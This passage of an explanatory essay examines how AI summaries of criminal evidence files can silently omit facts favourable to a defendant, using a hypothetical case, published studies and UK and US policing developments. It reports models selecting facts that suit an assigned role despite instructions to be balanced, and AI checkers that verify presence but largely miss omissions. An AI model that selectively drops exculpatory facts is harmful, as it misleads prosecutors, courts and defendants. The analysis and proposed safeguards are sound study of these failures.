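Iceland's Supreme Court gave one reason for caution, which was that the seized data included employees' private messages and details of many bank customers' finances. The mail server at Dana's employer raises the same problem, since most of its users have nothing to do with the invoices.

Some documents will also be legally privileged, such as the employer's correspondence with its own lawyers. Defence access can also expose mistakes in handling privileged material. When the Kaupþing defendants listened to their tapped calls, they found that investigators had recorded five conversations between two of them and their lawyers.

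Prosecutors may have to protect informants and can sometimes delay disclosing witnesses' statements. Hartline and colleagues point out that even open-file rules exempt some cases and types of information. If prosecutors can't search files outside a warrant, it is unclear whether they may give those files to a defendant to search instead, although the court in *Ganias* discussed defence access as one reason for keeping a complete copy.

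Full disclosure also disadvantages prosecutors because, as Chen notes, it reveals parts of their case they could lawfully have kept back. He warns that prosecutors who can't review a large data source might decide not to obtain it. If they didn't obtain the colleague's phone, and it contained the only evidence of who used Dana's password, neither side would have that evidence.

A defendant in custody may have no practical way to use what prosecutors hand over. Dana is most likely to recognise the message about the costume, but she can't if the jail has no computer that can open the files. Her lawyer would have to bring her selected documents, and the message might not be among them.

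### If the defence lawyer misses it

When prosecutors hand over evidence, much of the risk of missing something in it shifts from them to the defendant. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Skilling* that prosecutors have not suppressed evidence if the defendant could have found it through due diligence. Dana can at least argue that prosecutors suppressed the text if nobody ever gave it to her, but if it was among a million documents her lawyer received, she will probably have to argue instead that her lawyer was ineffective.

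Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), Dana would have to prove that her lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there was a reasonable probability of a different result without the lawyer's errors.

It would probably not be unreasonable in itself for Dana's lawyer to use AI to leave most of the collection unread. The defence lawyers in *Warshak* swore that they had a constitutional duty to review all the evidence in the government's possession, but the Sixth Circuit said they had cited no authority for one. The argument would be about how Dana's lawyer used the tool.

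Her claim would be strong if she had told her lawyer about the play, but the lawyer had accepted an AI tool's answer that the phone contained nothing useful and had not opened the messages from that hour. Opening them would have been quick and obviously worthwhile. Her claim would be much weaker if she had forgotten the play, and her lawyer had written careful instructions, read a sample of the rejected documents and still missed the text.

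Even with a strong claim, she would have to show that the text might have changed the verdict, and many *Brady* claims fail essentially the same test. With the weaker claim, she might have no remedy. The prosecution would have given her the alibi evidence, her lawyer would have made a reasonable search, and a court could hold that neither had violated her rights.

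## What is lost when an AI summary replaces the evidence?

A summary can leave out everything that helps a defendant without containing any false statements. If software ranks Dana's text about the costume near the bottom of a list, anyone who becomes suspicious can still scroll down and open it. But someone who has only a summary that omits the text can't open it and has no sign that it exists.

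A legal opinion on two AI tools in the UK asylum system makes a similar distinction. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the opinion warns that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing or organising the source. The two kinds of loss can also combine. If a ranking leaves out the costume text and a tool summarises only the documents that the ranking put in front of reviewers, even a good summary can't mention it.

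### Why checking every sentence isn't enough

A checker finds false statements in a summary by looking in the source for support for each sentence. Software has become fairly good at this. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But this kind of check examines only the statements in the summary, so it can't detect facts that were left out.

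Suppose the file in Dana's case contains 40 facts that matter, and four of them help her: the alibi text, the request for her password, the finance director's email, and a message in which she asked a colleague whether a supplier's prices were normal. An AI summary reports the other 36 accurately but omits these four.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the file supports | 36 ÷ 36 | 100% |
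| All important facts kept | 36 ÷ 40 | 90% |
| Facts favourable to Dana kept | 0 ÷ 4 | 0% |

A prosecutor who checked all 36 statements would find no mistake. Like recall in a document search, the 90% is an average, so it can be high even when a whole subgroup is lost.

A summary does not omit facts at random. It is supposed to keep what looks central, which in a file about false invoices means the invoices. If the software had dropped four facts at random, there would have been a 36% chance of losing at least one of the four favourable facts, but only a 1 in 91,390 chance of losing all four.

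Some omissions also make a summary false. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two AI products recorded it as care the patient had received. Similarly, a witness might say that Dana approved an invoice, then correct himself and say that he only saw her name on the approval. A summary that keeps the first remark and drops the correction misstates his evidence. Someone carelessly checking each sentence against the transcript could miss the error, because the first remark does appear there.

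### How much do AI summaries leave out?

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to a case file. It compared 12 models' summaries of 100 US lawsuits, most from 2025, with summaries that legal experts had written for a public archive of civil rights cases. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In one example, 14 documents were together about as long as five novels.

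Dou and colleagues used a checklist of 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The models' instructions defined all 26, but the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recall of 55.3% and precision of 66.6%. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than their recall.

Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. Their precision figure probably overstates how often models invented information, since true details that the expert had left out also counted against the model. Some of the omissions will also have been matters of taste, because an expert's summary is only one reasonable selection of details.

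Three other results are bad news for Dana. Models did worst on rare items, such as settlements and related cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for precision and recall fell by about 10% between the shortest files and the longest. And 78% of the experts' summaries contained important facts that fitted none of the 26 categories, about seven on average. On those facts, the best model's combined score was only 17.3 out of 100. An alibi could easily be a fact of that kind, because it may depend on a detail, such as a costume, that nobody knew to put on the checklist.

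#### Favourable and unfavourable facts

*Gavel* does not separate facts by which side they help. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, did this for 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Their method has four steps:

1. A model extracts every relevant fact from the judgment.
2. It labels each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side, which in criminal cases is the defence.
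3. It checks whether each fact appears in the summary.
4. The share of unfavourable facts that the summary includes is subtracted from the share of favourable ones.

OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the summaries in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, or with no assigned role. They tended to select facts that suited the assigned role, even when instructed to be balanced. The models acting as prosecutor, for example, were told to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts.

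AI summaries written for prosecutors may be only slightly more biased than those written for judges. In a preliminary test by Cho and colleagues, another model scored o1's summaries of court judgments for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they omitted. Summaries for prosecutors scored 0.15 points higher than those for judges, while those for defence lawyers scored 0.48 higher. But a court has already decided which facts to put in a judgment. The test did not include raw evidence files, which give a summariser far more to choose from.

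#### Counts from medicine

Medical researchers have counted omissions more directly. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations (invented statements). It also cites a study in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

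Lin and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out the ten most likely omissions from each summary, and two clinicians judged them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. That is a lot for a summary of one hospital stay, though it isn't an estimate of all the omissions, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates from each method tested.

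Such counts depend heavily on who decides what matters. Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes that three commercial AI products had written from medical consultations. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the suspected errors under a lenient standard, using the same reviewing model and evidence, the share counted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their study, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits.

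An error rate also depends on its denominator. One large study that Fox and colleagues cite found that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained hallucinations, and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. At that omission rate, a summary of a 500-sentence interview would leave out about 17 sentences, possibly including the only one about where Dana was.

No single omission rate from these studies can therefore be applied to criminal evidence. The finding that omissions are at least as common as inventions has better support, though the strict count by Fox and colleagues is an exception. The named models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial products were not identified by version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models that may omit less, but none of these studies tested them.

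### Can software notice what is missing?

As a safeguard, a second model could compare the summary with the file. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of that task. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened text, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a combined score for precision and recall of 71.2%. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into the poems and code, the three models they retested scored at least 86%.

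The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern if the only missing item is an alibi. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to link to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, but a person would have to find the omission first to know where to put the placeholder. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only 2025 models among its top scores.

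A more realistic test came in August 2026, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by Fox, Markham and colleagues. For their main evaluation, they built 495 pairs of medical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers counted how often an AI checker gave the faulty note the lower score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50%.

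Eight versions of the checker scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on missing ones. When given a single note without the correct version for comparison, none could usefully tell notes with omissions from complete ones. A checker that the researchers' own company uses in production scored 51.8% on omissions.

Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt made little difference. What did help was to stop asking whether anything was missing. For Dana's file, the better procedure would go like this:

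1. A model that has not seen the summary lists the important facts in the file.
2. A second check removes duplicates and anything that the file doesn't support.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers one question: is this in the summary?
4. The software reports the facts that are absent and how serious each omission is.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with similar instructions flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both are improvements, but even the long prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods also failed when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

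People don't seem to be much better than software at catching omissions. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they spotted omissions about as often as other mistakes. If a reader caught 30% of omissions and the software independently caught 37%, the two together would miss 44%.

The first step is also where Dana's alibi is most at risk. If the model that lists the facts rates a text about a costume as unimportant, it will leave the text off the list, and every later check will still pass. When two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details, they agreed barely more often than chance. With a written standard to follow, two models agreed fairly well. For a criminal file, that standard would have to specify what the defence is.

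Lin and colleagues found another way to decide what is important. They trained a model on summaries that clinicians had written before AI tools became common, so it learned what clinicians usually include. A version for prosecutors would have to learn from old case summaries or schedules, and it would probably learn their omissions too.

### Summaries on their way into criminal cases

English prosecutors may soon use AI to describe their unused material. Recommendation 8 of Fisher's review was that the official code of practice should provide for technology to help create schedules. In February 2026, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to write "clear, context-rich summaries" of the items on schedules, after successful pilots and a positive evaluation (recommendation 84). He also wants AI to summarise the initial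 details of the prosecution case, according to the Law Gazette.

An officer in a hurry might list several hundred texts on Dana's phone as "family messages", which gives nobody a reason to open the one about the costume. Software could do better because it can describe every message separately, however many there are. An entry such as "text to brother from school play, costume torn" would probably be enough for Dana's lawyer.

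According to Mondaq's *The future of disclosure*, HMRC, the UK tax authority, has already tried software that reads documents and writes schedule entries. Fisher saw a risk that such software could invent content or miss important points that a person with a wider knowledge of the case could pick out.

The government accepted both recommendations "with modifications" in July 2026. The Home Office says that police and prosecutors will introduce the technology in phases, starting with pilots, and must show in working conditions that its output is "accurate, consistent and fit for purpose" before using it more widely. Testing first is right, but "accurate" and "consistent" need careful definitions, because a tool that left out every alibi would be consistent, and the sentences it wrote could still be accurate.

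#### Police reports

Some police forces already use AI to write the first account of what happened. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of one such system, reported that 326 police agencies were piloting it. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried a tool that transcribed calls and produced summaries and draft reports, but has stopped using it, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

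The same force also tested a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluation compared the tool's reports with reports that people had written from different material. That comparison can show whether the tool writes well, but not what it left out, because nobody had a second account of the same interview to check against.

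Calder and colleagues list 17 risks from using large language models in policing and describe how an error can affect later decisions in a case. If software adds something to a weak witness statement, prosecutors may charge somebody they otherwise would not have charged. An omission can have the same effect. If the finance director told an officer that several people knew Dana's password, and the draft statement left that out, the case against her would look stronger to the prosecutor deciding whether to charge her.

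An Arizona court has refused to rely on an AI-assisted police report. A state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October 2026 on charges that included drink-driving. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes a note at the end of the trooper's statement. The note disclosed that a tool called Truleo AI had helped to generate the statement, and added: "All facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account."

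Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He found he could not determine probable cause, the level of suspicion needed to hold someone, and released the driver. The order did not end the case, and the driver then missed a trial date on 12 November.

The order was about who had written the report. Nobody argued that the software had left something out, and the trooper's note would not have revealed an omission. If the trooper had also told the software that the driver spoke clearly and walked steadily, and the draft had omitted both details, every statement in the report would still have come from the trooper's account.

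Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported on 24 November that the county's prosecutors have since emailed police agencies about AI disclosures. One danger is that officers will have a reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it can get a suspect released. A better response would be to keep the recording and the first AI draft so that a court could compare them with the final report.

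### Do readers go back to the source?

A summary does less harm if its readers also read the original. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is the most relevant public evidence on this, because the readers were officials deciding real claims. The department tested a tool that summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week phases in 2024, decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it.

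Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The published figure doesn't separate the two problems. Just 26 decision-makers answered a survey about the summaries. About six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only about 11 (42%) thought they contained the right amount of information.

The evaluation found that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. But specialists had first removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilot could not show what decision-makers do with a faulty summary.

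The tool cut the average time to review a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. So people probably still read the transcripts, but they may have read less of them or read faster. The department did not report which pages they opened.

Returning to the source was also awkward because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this was why they saved little time. In 11 interviews, nobody thought a summary had influenced a decision. People can be wrong about that, and they cannot notice the effect of a fact they never saw because the summary omitted it.

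According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the tool used ChatGPT-4, which is now several generations old. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister repeated the error figures and said the department had not yet put the summary tool into regular use. In another answer to Parliament, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) stressed that the tool is only an aid and that officials can't use it to decide a claim. An official is therefore responsible for each decision, but may not have read what the summary left out.

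Police officers may struggle to catch omissions from memory. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* points out that an officer won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct a transcript, and that comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. Such a comparison would use up most of the time a summary saves.

### Rules for safer summaries

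Several safeguards from document review can be adapted to summaries. Published experiments have included some of them, but none of the studies above tested any of them on a criminal evidence file.

| Rule | In Dana's case | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the file in parts, with a fixed list of questions | Ask of every part where Dana was and who else could use her account | Raised recall by 28 points in tests by Dou and colleagues |
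| Score favourable facts separately | Report "0 of 4" beside "36 of 40" | Cho and colleagues did this with court judgments |
| Plant facts | Add an invented alibi to a test copy and see whether the summary mentions it | Fox and colleagues planted omissions in medical notes, to test checkers rather than summaries |
| Write separate accounts for and against | Ask for a second summary that makes the best case for Dana | Roles changed which facts models selected; the effect on decisions is untested |
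| List what the tool did not read | Name every unread, unopened or shortened file | Untested |
| Link each statement to its source | Let the reader click from a statement to the email behind it | Users of a Home Office policy search tool found its information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
| Keep the originals open | Give the prosecutor and Dana's lawyer the whole file | The asylum pilot did not report how much of the originals people read |

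The fixed list of questions has the best supporting evidence. When Dou and colleagues had models read each file in chunks and update a checklist, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' ordinary summaries. The gain applies only to items on the list, so the defence should help write it.

Scoring favourable facts separately would be the most informative test for the government's pilots, but somebody who understands the defence would have to read each test file and list those facts before the software summarises it. If a tool kept all 40 favourable facts across ten files like Dana's, its true omission rate for such facts could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the tool would have to keep all 300 favourable facts in 75 files. A national pilot could manage 75 files, though it may need more because facts from the same file are likely to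 be missed together.

Planted facts take less work to test with because the tester already knows what to look for. The precautions for planted documents also apply to planted facts, and the position of the facts should vary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a model may under-represent a speaker in a debate because of when they spoke, regardless of what they said. A tester could put the same alibi near the beginning, middle and end of a file and compare the three summaries.

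Two separate accounts are probably safer than one meant to be balanced, because instructions to write a balanced summary achieved little in the Swiss study. There, o1's summaries of criminal judgments averaged 670 words when it wrote for a defence lawyer and 337 when it was given no role, so a second account also makes room for more facts. The defence account may overstate Dana's case, but a prosecutor can check an overstatement against the file, which isn't possible for a fact that neither account mentions.

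A list of unread material has to include unread parts of files as well as whole files. When a case was too long for a model, Dou and colleagues cut text from the end of each document until the case fitted. They reported the cuts, which were reasonable in an experiment. A commercial tool that made the same cuts without disclosing them could omit the last page of every witness statement, where a witness might correct an earlier answer.

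Linking a summary's statements to their sources would have helped the asylum officials, and it makes false statements easier to catch. It doesn't reveal omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no link. To find a missing fact, someone needs the original file and a reason to search it, and the person whose case it is usually has the best reason.

That person also has to know that a summary exists. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that asylum applicants are not told when officials use these tools on their cases. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that analyses police video, says that contesting an AI-generated claim requires knowing that AI produced it and having the footage it cites, the model version, a log of the output and the tool's error rates. Police hold most of this, and defendants see it only if prosecutors disclose it. To contest an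 omission, Dana's lawyer would also need the tool's instructions, which might show that nobody told it to look for evidence in her favour.
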